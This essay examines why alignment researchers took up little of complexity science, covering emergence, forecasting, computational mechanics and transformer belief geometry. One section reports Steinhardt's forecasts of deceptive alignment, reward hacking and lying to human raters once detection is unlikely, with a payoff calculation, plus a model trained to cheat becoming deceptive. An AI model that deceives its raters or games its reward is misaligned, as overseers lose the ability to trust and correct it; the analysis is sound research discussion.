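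This gave Baker a reason to group the topics together but no new predictions about economies or brains, and he did not claim any. He called Krakauer's framing controversial, and in a footnote he left open whether complexity scientists in general were crackpots.

Several commenters remained unconvinced. One had tried complexity science a few times and liked some of its questions, but thought its methods and answers offered little. This commenter was annoyed that complexity scientists tended to imply they had answers. Another had looked at the field briefly and seen a "random hodgepodge" of subjects, plus an unsystematic attempt to study agency and self-reference.

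A third commenter doubted that thinking is what makes these systems special, since it can be hard to predict whether eddies will form when two fluids meet but easy to predict that an employee will quit if his employer stops paying him. The commenter suggested that the field was really about difficulty. The reply was that hard problems in economics and chemistry need not have similar solutions. That is also djbinder's complaint about studying all the animals that are not lemurs, and Krakauer's definition answers it only if systems with thinking parts share problems that other systems lack. One reader explained the presence of chemistry without appealing to thinking. The equations for a reaction in a well-mixed liquid have the same form as those that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease.

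The field also had defenders in the thread. One agreed that its methods often look shallow but had found it useful to restate problems in terms of networks. Another compared complexity science to neural networks before researchers had enough data and computing power. In the 1990s John Holland had to write the rules for the agents in his model Echo by hand, whereas researchers can now use trained networks as agents. This commenter said they would not be very surprised if complexity scientists made more progress on alignment than alignment researchers did. They were also unsurprised that language models improve with size according to power laws. Someone replied that computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, made this unsurprising to them too, but neither commenter cited a forecast made beforehand.

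### Emergence as a premise for forecasting

Wei and colleagues adapted their definition of emergent abilities from Jacob Steinhardt, who used emergence to make forecasts. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he praised a paper about large AI models for identifying emergence as a major theme, but complained that it had not followed the idea to its conclusion. He tried to do so in *More Is Different for AI*, a blog series that began in January 2022 and was named after Anderson's essay.

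Steinhardt called any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale "emergence", and a sharp change of this kind a "phase transition". *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* gives examples from the history of AI:

- Warren Weaver suggested translating by statistical methods in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988, when storage was becoming affordable. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
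- GPT-3's score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained it to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.
- In "grokking", a network gets every training example right after 1,000 steps but fails on nearly all new ones. After about 100,000 steps it suddenly starts to get the new ones right as well.

Steinhardt dated four phase transitions in AI to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends in the field would break more and more often. Most machine-learning researchers forecast by extending trends, and he pointed out that the increasingly frequent breaks were themselves a trend. He offered to bet on more phase transitions, though he admitted that his list probably favoured recent events. A reader objected that all his evidence came from experiments, so it did not show that philosophical thinking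 predicts any better. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths. He thought researchers gave data about 95 per cent of the weight in their forecasts, and wanted the split between data and philosophical thinking to be closer to half and half.

The forecast of more qualitative changes came true later in 2022, when Wei and colleagues published their list of emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues' work on metrics counts against calling most of these changes phase transitions, but Steinhardt's definition of emergence does not require suddenness. His bet is hard to settle because he named no metric and gave no rule for counting broken trends, so nobody can say whether broken trends have become more frequent.

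In a footnote to *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt wrote that emergence "doesn't mean that we can just predict whatever we want", and that a forecaster needs a reason to expect a specific ability. His example was deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its trainers did not intend, understands that it is in training and plans ahead. Such a model would do what its trainers want until training ends, because otherwise the training would change it. Steinhardt first thought this was crazy, since the systems of the time were bad at planning. He came to discount that objection because planning is useful for many tasks and could emerge. He kept other doubts, including that a model with the intended goal would do just as well in training. He expected something similar to happen, but with many different details, so his forecast is too loose to score.

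The same post contrasts AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built by stacking uranium in layers. Nothing would happen with 56 layers, but an uncontrolled pile of 57 would kill everyone nearby. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful measurement, and he had cadmium rods to control the reaction. Steinhardt thought AI researchers had no equivalent of any of these. The chain reaction was emergent by Steinhardt's definition, but Fermi needed nuclear physics to predict when it would occur.

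In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Steinhardt gave two reasons for expecting particular abilities. An ability that models lack is likely to appear if it would help them predict their training data. A complicated strategy is likely to replace a simple one when models become good enough to carry it out. He applied the latter to deception. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a lie that nobody notices gets 6.5 and a lie that someone catches gets 1. If the model escapes detection with probability *p*, lying pays when

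6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6,

which means that *p* must be above about 0.91. A model that could fool people 90 per cent of the time would therefore never tell such lies, and one that could do so 92 per cent of the time always would. In practice the change would be more gradual, because some questions are easier to lie about than others.

This small model meets Yudkowsky's standard, with or without the word "emergent", because it specifies the rewards and has testable consequences. For example, if people gave a detected lie 3 points instead of 1, lying would become worthwhile at about 86 per cent.

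Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that deception and optimization would both lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. He defined optimization as choosing among a wide range of actions based on their long-term consequences. In the OpenAI experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive. This links cheating with deception, but the cheating came first and the researchers caused it, so the result does not settle his forecast.

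Steinhardt was more accurate in a less prominent remark, where he wrote that language models can take on different personas, some harmful, and that a prompt or a search result might trigger one. Two years later, Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to such personas. Steinhardt had identified an important part of the mechanism, but he did not predict that training on bad advice about cars could activate them.

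### How an observer tracks a hidden process

Computational mechanics is the clearest example of a method alignment researchers took from complexity science. James Crutchfield, whose experiments with Mitchell had failed to support the "edge of chaos" idea, developed it with colleagues to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In 2001, he and one of those colleagues, Cosma Shalizi, published a general account of what a predictor must remember about the past.

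The theory imagines a process with hidden states. At each step the process emits a symbol and moves to a state, which may be the one it was already in. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols has a belief about the present state, in the form of a probability for each one. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) describes this belief, or "mixed state", as the observer's best guess. When a symbol *x* arrives, the belief η changes to

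η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is a row of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* will emit *x* and move to state *j*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries in the numerator, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula applies Bayes's theorem to a state that changes over time.

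One example is a process with two states, A and B. From A, it is equally likely to emit 1 and stay or to emit 0 and move to B. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. In the long run it is in A two-thirds of the time, so an observer who has seen no symbols starts with a belief of 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. The probability that the first symbol will be 1 is (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1), or 2/3.

The probability that the process starts in A and emits 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it starts in B and emits 1 is also 1/3. In both cases the process is then in A, so if the first symbol is 1, dividing by the total of 2/3 gives a belief of 1 in A. If the first symbol is 0, the process must have moved to B.

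| Symbol just seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

This observer needs only one symbol to find out the state, but a small change to the rules makes the task much harder. Suppose that A always emits 1 and then either stays or moves to B, while B either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, with equal probability in each case. After a 0, the observer still knows that the process is in A. With each 1 that follows, the probability it assigns to A falls, to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, without ever reaching zero. The process has only two states, but there is no limit to how many different beliefs the observer may need. Predicting a process can therefore take much more memory than generating it.

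Two beliefs can also give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. If a process repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit, an observer who starts with no idea of its position and sees 01 knows that the next digit will be random and the one after it will be 0. An observer who instead sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both observers give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being 1. For the digit after that, the first is certain of a 0, while the second gives a 1 a 75 per cent chance. A good predictor therefore has to keep the two beliefs distinct, even if it only forecasts one symbol at a time.

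### Belief geometry inside transformers

A language model trained to predict the next token is in much the same position as this observer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, contain these beliefs. Shai and a co-author were affiliated with PIBBSS, Ammann's organisation.

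Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The beliefs that an ideal observer of Mess3 could reach form a fractal. The researchers worked out its shape from theory, then looked for it in the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The stream had 64 dimensions, and they used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice that best matched the beliefs. The slice contained the fractal, which had formed gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

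Another experiment by Shai and colleagues is better evidence than the fractal that a transformer keeps track of more than the probabilities for the next symbol. In Mess3, the belief can be calculated from those probabilities, which a transformer has to work out anyway, so the fractal alone can't show this. The other experiment used a process that emits two random bits followed by their "exclusive or". An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between beliefs inside the network closely matched those in the theory (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full pattern, but all the layers together did.

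A network that predicts perfectly must have this information somewhere, so finding it is less surprising than it may sound. But the network need not store it in a form that linear regression can read. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the "exclusive or" task without storing it that way. Shai and colleagues therefore found something in trained networks that the theory did not guarantee. They acknowledged that they had used tiny processes, with at most five states and three symbols, and had not shown that the network used these beliefs to make its predictions.

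### Larger models and more realistic text

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai compared two kinds of neural network and found that both preserved the angles between beliefs. Some of the processes the researchers studied had hidden states that followed the mathematics of quantum theory.

The next experiment, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), examined how a network stores beliefs on several subjects at once. It combined five independent processes, each with three dimensions, into a single stream of symbols. Storing a probability for every combination would require 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions, while tracking each process separately would require only 5 × 2, or 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity.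 The processes also occupied nearly separate directions, although nothing in the data marked them as five separate processes.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information. Early in training, the networks still tracked them separately. When there was enough noise, their representations later expanded into more dimensions and their predictions improved. The theory of ideal prediction doesn't imply that a network should start with the worse method, so this is a finding about how transformers learn.

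In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six publicly available language models trained by others on ordinary data. They showed each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes. Linear regression recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief inside a model with an unrelated one made its predictions much worse, which suggests that the model was using the original belief.

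Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models could predict well, and the results were weaker for the smallest model. The models' forecasts also fell short of the beliefs represented inside them. In the model studied most closely, the forecasts were typically about as good as forecasts based on only the last three to five letters, although activity in its earlier layers often contained enough information to do better.

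Sequences of single letters are still very unlike English. Nobody can write down all the hidden states behind ordinary prose, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one hidden variable to it. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, he steered it at each token towards one of eight unrelated features arranged in a ring. At each step, the feature had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new model on the text and compared its activity with the beliefs of an ideal observer.

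The fit was much weaker than in the toy experiments, with an R² of 0.49. A model trained on text where the feature could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognising the features rather than learning how they changed. But as the theory implies, the difference between the two models vanished in the part of each document before the first change of feature, where information about the ring doesn't help. The new model also arranged the eight features in a ring. Jerpelea noticed that traces of the previous feature could have produced his first picture of this ring, so he repeated the test without them. The correct order still fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders.

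*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that respond to each other. Its examples of collective behaviour include a group of AI agents that worked together to break into computer systems. The paper proves that any two linked streams of symbols can be described as the output of two interacting agents. Describing them this way therefore rules out nothing, which was Yudkowsky's objection to "emergence". But the description can still be more compact. If each agent has three states and three possible actions, tracking everything jointly takes up to 26 dimensions, while tracking the agents separately takes at most 10.

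Transformers trained on such streams tracked the agents separately. Ehrlich and colleagues could change the part of a network's activity that represented one agent and make the network predict as if that agent had a different history. This moved the predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones, though the method did not work well for every process. They also found that a coarser description of the agents' behaviour can destroy the separation and require more dimensions, so leaving out detail does not always make a system simpler.

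For processes like these, computational mechanics meets the 2007 standard, because the researcher specifies the hidden states and probabilities, derives the shape of the beliefs and then checks whether the network contains it. The general framework is much less informative, because any stream of symbols can come from a process with enough hidden states. It also doesn't explain how a transformer works out the information a good predictor must have. The experiments that changed beliefs inside a network show that the network uses them, but researchers still need to find out how it updates them.

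### Singular learning theory and the question of credit

Computational mechanics describes what a trained model keeps track of as it reads. Singular learning theory, which alignment researchers have also taken up, describes which solutions a learner settles on during training. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it. Standard statistical theory assumes that different parameters give different predictions, but neural networks violate this assumption. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the parameters involved but not the outputs.

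Watanabe worked out how a Bayesian learner behaves in such cases. After *n* examples, the learner prefers the group of similar solutions with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error of the best solution in the group. The number λ measures complexity, and is lower when a larger share of nearby parameters work almost as well. Errors count for more as *n* grows, because *n* increases much faster than its logarithm.

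Suppose a complicated solution has an average error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. The learner favors the simple solution until 0.01*n* exceeds 5 log *n*, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches to the complicated one. This switch is a phase transition, and the formula predicts when it will happen. But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while companies train networks by making many small adjustments to reduce the error. Researchers therefore have to test whether the sudden changes they see in real training have the same cause.

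This method draws on Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry, but little on complexity science. Its terminology of phase transitions comes from statistical physics, as djbinder would expect.

The case for crediting computational mechanics is stronger. Crutchfield and his collaborators studied the whole set of beliefs an observer can reach, and the shapes that Shai and colleagues looked for in transformers came from that work, although the rule for updating beliefs is standard statistics, which Ehrlich and colleagues call Bayesian filtering. Sarah Marzen and Paul Riechers, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had already published with Crutchfield. Habryka had asked to hear about more of the field's successes in December 2023, five months before the paper appeared.

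## How far the essays and the field's training explain the low uptake of complexity science

Alignment researchers have taken up computational mechanics, but they have made far less use of the rest of complexity science, including agent-based models. One LessWrong user asked why complexity science wasn't popular on the site after discovering the field in a 2019 book about movement and exercise. The book argued that people can often steer an adaptive system better by setting constraints than by giving it a detailed plan. For example, someone might get fit by living in a place that requires a lot of walking, instead of following an exercise schedule. The user thought this was plausible and very important.

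Rationalists may have neglected complexity science because Yudkowsky's essays put them off it, or because the community consists largely of programmers and mathematicians, whose training led them to prefer other methods. The essays or the training are a cause only if more rationalists would have taken up complexity science without them. Showing that rationalists read the essays or studied computing, and also neglected complexity science, is not enough to establish this.

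### Who cites the essay, and why

Some of the people who answered the user's question did draw on Yudkowsky. One called complex systems a "non-apple", his term for a category, like "everything that isn't an apple", whose members may have nothing else in common. This commenter granted that people did real work under the label of complex systems, but thought that nothing unified the work. The commenter also thought that words like "emergence" were synonyms for "magic". Another person quoted Yudkowsky in support of a similar argument, that there is no reason to study emergence in itself. Gliders and biological evolution are both examples of emergence, this person argued, but understanding them doesn't help anyone predict the stock market.

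*The Futility of Emergence* objected to offering the word "emergence" as an explanation. These commenters went further than Yudkowsky and used his objection to doubt the whole field of complexity science, on the grounds that its subjects share little more than a word. They may be right, but that depends on whether the subjects obey common principles, which nobody can find out by examining how people talk.

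The best-informed answer came from someone who had read a book on complex systems, studied a set of lectures and followed the Santa Fe Institute for a few years, and it did not use the essay. This person thought that complexity scientists' results were nearly always technically correct, but that it was rarely obvious how far their models generalised. The scientists wanted a general theory of which kinds of system produce which large-scale behaviour, and this person thought "emergence" would not be much use to anyone until they had one. The conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's, but it rests on the lack of such a theory.

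Some people apparently did use the essay as a rebuke. In 2010 a LessWrong user complained that linking to it whenever an opponent said "emergent" was hard to distinguish from an applause light, Yudkowsky's term for a remark that wins approval without telling anyone anything. The user thought "emergent" was a useful label for things that follow from a theory by steps nobody has yet worked out, as most of chemistry follows from quantum mechanics. Someone replied by rewriting the user's sentence about chemistry without the word and said that nothing was missing.

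So at least some readers had learned Yudkowsky's deletion test well enough to use it on each other. But several people in the same discussion sided with the user. One recalled that commenters had already "adequately dismantled" the essay, and another thought the error it describes was mostly limited to people trying to build human-level AI.

In 2011, LessWrong readers reread the Sequences one essay at a time. When they reached the essay on emergence, one reader described a conversation with their mother, an experienced field biologist, who had suggested that free will might be an emergent property. The reader replied that everything in the brain results from neurons firing, so her remark was "correct, but unhelpful". The essays seem to have influenced this reply, but the exchange doesn't show that they influenced anyone's choice of research.

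Other readers in 2011 were still arguing with the essay. One suggested that a program's emergent features are harder to maintain than directly coded ones, the sort of prediction Yudkowsky had asked for. Another gave neural networks as a counterexample, because they work well whatever the details of their individual neurons.

When djbinder attacked complexity science in 2021, he cited Yudkowsky's essay in only one sentence, about the emptiness of the word "emergence". His arguments about power laws and critical points came from physics and didn't depend on that sentence. The writer he was criticising also agreed with Yudkowsky that emergence isn't a sufficient explanation, but recommended complexity science anyway. We therefore can't infer much about someone's view of the field from their acceptance of the essay.

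Yudkowsky's general standards may have had more effect than this one essay. After a talk in Rotterdam, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned the speaker that advocating "a complex systems approach" could be an applause light, since nobody would claim that complex phenomena don't need complexity. The commenter, who was not hostile to the field, listed six kinds of model that the speaker might use and asked for a model that explained something new or did better than a rival.

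Another reader answered that some people focus on what they can measure and predict, while others focus on shifting patterns that depend on context. This reader had tried and failed to explain the second outlook to effective altruists, because they tended to hear only a suggestion for more accurate modelling. An advocate with nothing more definite to offer will probably fail to persuade this audience, whatever its members have read about emergence.

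Counting links to the essay would also exaggerate its authority, because DragonGod and *Emergence Spirals*, for example, cite it to disagree with it.

Oliver Habryka's doubts about complexity science matter more than most people's because he runs LessWrong. In his 2023 conversation with Nora Ammann, Habryka never mentioned the essay. His doubts came from his own reading, including two papers by Simon DeDeo. He had once been a fan of network science but lost interest. He said he was always looking for good mathematical models of natural phenomena but rarely found one labelled "complex systems", and he usually ended up studying biology, physics, AI or mathematics instead. The Sequences did influence him through Yudkowsky's use of evolution as an analogy for alignment, which had a big effect on him, and he wanted to see more work like it.

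People can't reliably tell what has influenced them. Someone who learned that "emergence" is an empty word may read a Santa Fe paper less patiently years later without remembering why. But the essays may also have recorded an existing attitude among the community's founders. Yudkowsky and Wilson were already arguing with Loosemore about complex systems in 2005, and newcomers could have picked up the attitude from people like them without reading anything about emergence.

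### What LessWrong readers study

Many newcomers read the Sequences. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 552 people said how much of the Sequences they had read. Of these, 328 had read about half or more, including 211 who had read all or nearly all, and only 51 had never looked at them. Most respondents therefore had a good chance of coming across Yudkowsky's argument. It could have contributed to the low uptake of complexity science, but these figures don't show that it did.

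The survey also asked what people currently worked on or studied, and 526 answered. These are the fields most relevant to complexity science:

| Field | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Practical computing | 183 | 34.8% |
| AI | 82 | 15.6% |
| Other academic computing | 32 | 6.1% |
| Mathematics | 29 | 5.5% |
| Engineering | 29 | 5.5% |
| Finance and economics | 22 | 4.2% |
| Physics | 17 | 3.2% |
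| Other social science | 11 | 2.1% |
| Biology | 10 | 1.9% |
| Psychology | 6 | 1.1% |

Computing and mathematics together account for 62 per cent. Physics, biology, psychology, economics and the other social sciences, where many complexity scientists work, account for 12.5 per cent. This would be expected if the field's training explains the low uptake of complexity science.

But the figures come from people who chose to answer, and about three-quarters of them found the survey on LessWrong. The number of respondents also varies from year to year. There were 3,083 in 2016, but only 186 in the survey that *2022 Survey Results* describes. The question was about current work or study, so a physicist who had become a programmer would count as a programmer. The figures also don't separate AI safety researchers from other respondents. LessWrong readers and AI safety researchers overlap, since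 many respondents wrote in "AI safety" when asked what other communities they belonged to, but the survey is only a rough guide to the researchers.

People in practical computing are the largest group in the table, outnumbering mathematicians by more than six to one. They don't fit the stereotype of a community that loves proofs, since most programmers find out what their code does by running it and few prove theorems about it. If training determined preferences, they ought to like agent-based models, which researchers also study by running them.

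Individual cases also count against the field's training as an explanation. Physics supplied much of complexity science, but djbinder, a physicist by background, rejects the field, while Hendrycks, who came from machine learning, recommends it. A commenter under Habryka and Ammann's conversation cited a study of how mathematical formulas are spread across subjects, which found that methods cluster by subject, but not drastically. If that finding is right, training in one subject need not tie anyone to one kind of mathematics, but another reader doubted that the study could have detected strong clustering.

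### A taste for proofs

Training could still matter by shaping what people find satisfying. This seems most likely in agent foundations, where researchers try to prove theorems about idealised agents.

When Santiago Cifuentes introduced himself in LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, he had been a fellow of Dovetail, a research programme in agent foundations, since November 2025. He was extending theorems which show that any agent able to achieve certain things must contain a model of its world, and he hoped to find a more general definition of a world model. He had come to LessWrong looking for material on rationality, and had found the Sequences "quite revealing". One fellow can't show how common this route is, but it is the one we would expect if the community's reading and tastes explain the low uptake of complexity science.

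A proof applies to any system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. An agent-based model shows only what happened in the runs the researcher tried, under rules the researcher chose. Someone who expects only one chance to make a powerful AI safe therefore has good reason to want a proof, whatever they studied at university. However, assumptions strict enough to support a theorem may not hold for any real neural network.

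A commenter under the 2023 conversation thought that complexity science differs from traditional physics and mathematics partly in its aesthetics. The commenter thought that mathematicians who study graphs could have made Albert-László Barabási's discoveries about real networks a decade earlier, but would have found the work distasteful. To them the internet is "just one graph", and studying it requires a lot of data and probably won't produce neat theorems. Complexity scientists think an important system is worth studying for that reason, and expect to find interesting mathematics by looking closely at it. The commenter wished that more people in AI safety shared this taste, and thought that existing work often lacked either the deep theory that physicists aim for or the attention to reality that complexity scientists bring.

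The commenter was partly guessing at how mathematicians would feel, but the explanation can be checked. If alignment researchers like exact theory, they should adopt the most mathematical parts of complexity science first. They did adopt computational mechanics, which has precise definitions and theorems, and have made less use of agent-based modelling. But computational mechanics also yielded testable predictions about networks, so people who cared only about results had just as much reason to adopt it.

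Phil Goetz, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as philgoetz, extended the criticism to AI safety as a whole. He wrote that the field's philosophical foundations assume linearity and analytic solvability. A system is linear if the combined effect of two changes is the sum of their separate effects, and analytically solvable if a formula gives its behaviour. He also complained that the field distrusts noise and evolution and believes that words have clear and stable boundaries. He thought all this was especially true of ideas that go back to Yudkowsky. In another comment he added that the field prefers analysis to experiment and proof to statistics, because the problem of controlling AI attracts people who value certainty and order.

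Goetz preferred stability that comes from constant adjustment. A four-legged robot that plans the position of every leg is easy to knock over, he wrote, while a one-legged robot stays up by hopping in whatever direction it is falling. He thought evolution, free markets and brains show how noisy systems with many equal parts can survive shocks and even become more complex. He also found it ironic that AI began to succeed when researchers replaced hand-written rules with machine learning, while people working on safety still wanted the certainty those rules were supposed to provide.

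Goetz was right that agent foundations favours proofs, but a preference for proofs is compatible with an interest in dynamic systems. Control engineers, who design the feedback that keeps robots upright, also try to prove that their designs are stable. The problems in agent foundations are also often far from linear, since many involve agents that reason about themselves. His description fits the rest of AI safety much less well, because researchers there have done many experiments on trained networks, including the work on emergent misalignment. Goetz feared that his criticism wasn't specific enough. It also concerns Yudkowsky's whole outlook, and if Goetz is right about that, the essays on emergence may be another effect of the outlook and not the cause of the field's preferences.

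A commenter on *On Complexity Science* argued that people who approach the field with too much scepticism miss work relevant to their own questions. The commenter said complexity scientists had already investigated several of the favourite topics of agent foundations, including "embedded agency" (agents that are part of the world they reason about) and "robust delegation" (how to hand a task to a more capable agent without it going wrong). If the commenter is right, a difference in subject matter alone can't explain why agent foundations researchers neglected complexity science.

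### How a community passes on its preferences

Sociologists call a group's shared habits of producing and judging knowledge its "epistemic culture". In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one around AI safety. They examined this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that its efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other. If so, newcomers may learn which methods are respectable from the same people who offer them advice, money and readers.

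Goetz's complaint about one competition suggests how this could happen. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, invited people to change its mind about AI and acknowledged that it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem. But it asked for data and arguments that would change its probabilities for particular events. Goetz pointed out that nobody could win by arguing that the Fund should be asking about something else. He wrote that it "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart", meaning its project timetable. A complexity scientist who saw the danger in the interactions between many systems might have had trouble entering. The Fund may have asked for probabilities so that it could compare entries, but this would still have put unfamiliar approaches at a disadvantage.

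Habits like these could prolong the neglect of any field, but they don't explain why the community neglected complexity science in particular when it welcomed ideas from many other fields.

### Few successes

The simplest rival explanation is that complexity science had achieved too little, as Ammann partly conceded to Habryka. She also advised people to choose a phenomenon and look for whoever was modelling it well, rather than study complexity science as such. She had found the field's better work that way. In 2021 djbinder had asked what the Santa Fe Institute's great successes were. He had looked at its programme on the evolution of human languages, which seemed to him to be fringe research by the standards of mainstream linguists.

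Even people who liked complexity economics admitted that it was hard to do well. One commenter on the 2023 conversation explained that economists who drop the usual simplifying assumptions have to choose among a huge number of replacements, which makes their simulations hard to get right. The commenter thought the approach might only need more time and effort, but worried that this sounded like the claim that real communism has never been tried.

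People outside the rationalist community also had doubts. Habryka had noticed that economics bloggers rarely discussed complexity economics. The commenter who wrote about aesthetics knew people who had applied physics to economic systems and struggled to survive in physics departments, where colleagues asked whether the work belonged there. Few of these economists and physicists are likely to have got their opinions from Yudkowsky. Whatever made them reluctant could have made rationalists reluctant too, even without the essays.

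But a lack of successes can't be the whole explanation, because rationalists supported agent foundations for years even though it too had few practical successes. Ammann said she didn't know of very many examples outside complexity science that excited her either. Rationalists were evidently willing to be patient with research they thought was aimed at the right problem.

### One powerful system or many ordinary ones

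Many AI safety researchers thought the right problem to work on was a single, very powerful AI. If one system could outwit everybody, the urgent question is what that system will try to do, and simulating thousands of less capable agents won't help much in answering it. Complexity science becomes more relevant if the danger comes from many AI systems that trade, compete and adapt to each other.

Much of the work Ammann recommended was about this latter possibility. She mentioned research on what happens when language models interact outside the laboratory, on agents made up of smaller agents, and on an "ascended economy", in which AI-run companies do business with each other and people no longer matter. Someone replying to a comment on the conversation agreed that this side of the subject needed attention. They thought the classic arguments about AI risk had become clearer in recent years,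 but that nobody had yet stated the case about complex systems and emergent risks as clearly.

If this explanation is correct, interest should grow as companies deploy more AI agents. There are some signs of this, such as the 2026 paper by Ehrlich and colleagues on interacting agents. But that paper also built on earlier successes with single networks, so it doesn't show which of the two causes matters more.

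### Economics and game theory as substitutes

Rationalists usually analyzed large social systems with economics and game theory. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is one of the community's best-known essays. It uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, as an image of competition that makes everyone worse off. A quarter of respondents to the relevant question in the 2023 survey had read all or nearly all of a collection of Alexander's posts.

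Alexander imagined a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1. A farm can stop its own waste by running a filter, which costs $300 a month. If *k* of the other farms are polluting the lake, a farm's monthly profit is

- with a filter: 1,000 − *k* − 300 = 700 − *k*
- without a filter: 1,000 − *k* − 1 = 999 − *k*

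A farm is $299 better off without the filter, whatever the others do. If every owner follows this reasoning, all the farms pollute and earn nothing, although each would earn $700 if they all used filters. No owner chose this outcome, but nobody needs to call it emergent or run a simulation to see why it happens. An agent-based model would be worth building if the outcome depended on things the formula leaves out, such as which owners trust each other or how quickly they notice that a neighbour is cheating.

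In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky applies similar ideas to institutions and asks when an ordinary person can expect to do better than the experts. He looks for decision-makers who gain nothing by doing the right thing, useful information that can't reach them, and systems with so many faults that nobody acting alone can improve them. Complexity scientists would recognise the last problem as part of their subject. Yudkowsky dislikes the word "emergence", but he still studied how a system's parts interact.

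Habryka also thought that MIRI's game theory work on "transparent" games was more relevant than most complexity science to studying how people's predictions affect one another. In these games the players are programs that can read each other's code. One example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. MIRI researchers studied a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

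Training does not easily explain the popularity of economics. Only 4.2 per cent of respondents worked in or studied finance or economics, hardly more than the share in physics. Many programmers evidently learned enough economics to find it useful, so they could have learned some complexity science too. Robin Hanson's posts may have mattered more than training, because they introduced readers of the original blog to economic reasoning from the beginning, often by applying it to subjects they already cared about.

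### Weighing the causes

The essays probably had a small effect of their own. They gave sceptics a quick reply and made "emergence" an awkward word to use on LessWrong, which may have discouraged people with only a passing interest. But the best-informed sceptics gave other reasons for their doubts, and complexity science also had trouble winning over economists and physicists who had no connection with LessWrong.

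Researchers' formal training probably mattered less than what they found convincing. A taste for exact theory helps explain why some alignment researchers were patient with agent foundations but not with complexity science, as does their focus on a single powerful AI. Complexity science's shortage of clear successes seems to be the most important cause, especially because economics and game theory already offered a way to think about many of the same problems. This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

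A survey of researchers could improve on it. Berg (2024), in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reported on about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists. A survey of similar size could ask people what they had studied, whether they had read the essays and whether they had ever tried to use complexity science. The answers would need careful analysis, because people who study computing may also be more likely to read Yudkowsky. Suppose a survey of 400 people gave these results:

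| Group | People | Interested in complexity science |
|---|---|---|
| Read the essays, studied computing or mathematics | 160 | 16 |
| Read the essays, studied something else | 40 | 12 |
| Did not read them, studied computing or mathematics | 40 | 4 |
| Did not read them, studied something else | 160 | 48 |

In this example, the essays have no effect on interest in complexity science. Whether or not they had read the essays, 10 per cent of those who studied computing or mathematics are interested, and 30 per cent of those who studied something else. If we ignore what people studied, the essays seem to cut interest almost in half, because 14 per cent of readers are interested, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

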